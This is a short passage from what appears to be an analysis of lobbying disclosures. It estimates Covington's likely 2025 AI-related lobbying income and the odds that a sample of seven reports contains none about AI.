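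The industry-wide figures give some idea of how much AI lobbying to expect from a firm of Covington's size. If AI-related reports had accounted for the same share of its income as they did for lobbying firms in general, they would have brought in about $300,000 in 2025. LegiStorm puts Covington's median contract at $50,000, which would mean around six AI-related reports out of perhaps 84 quarterly reports. A random sample of seven reports from that year would then have about a 60 percent chance of containing none related to AI.
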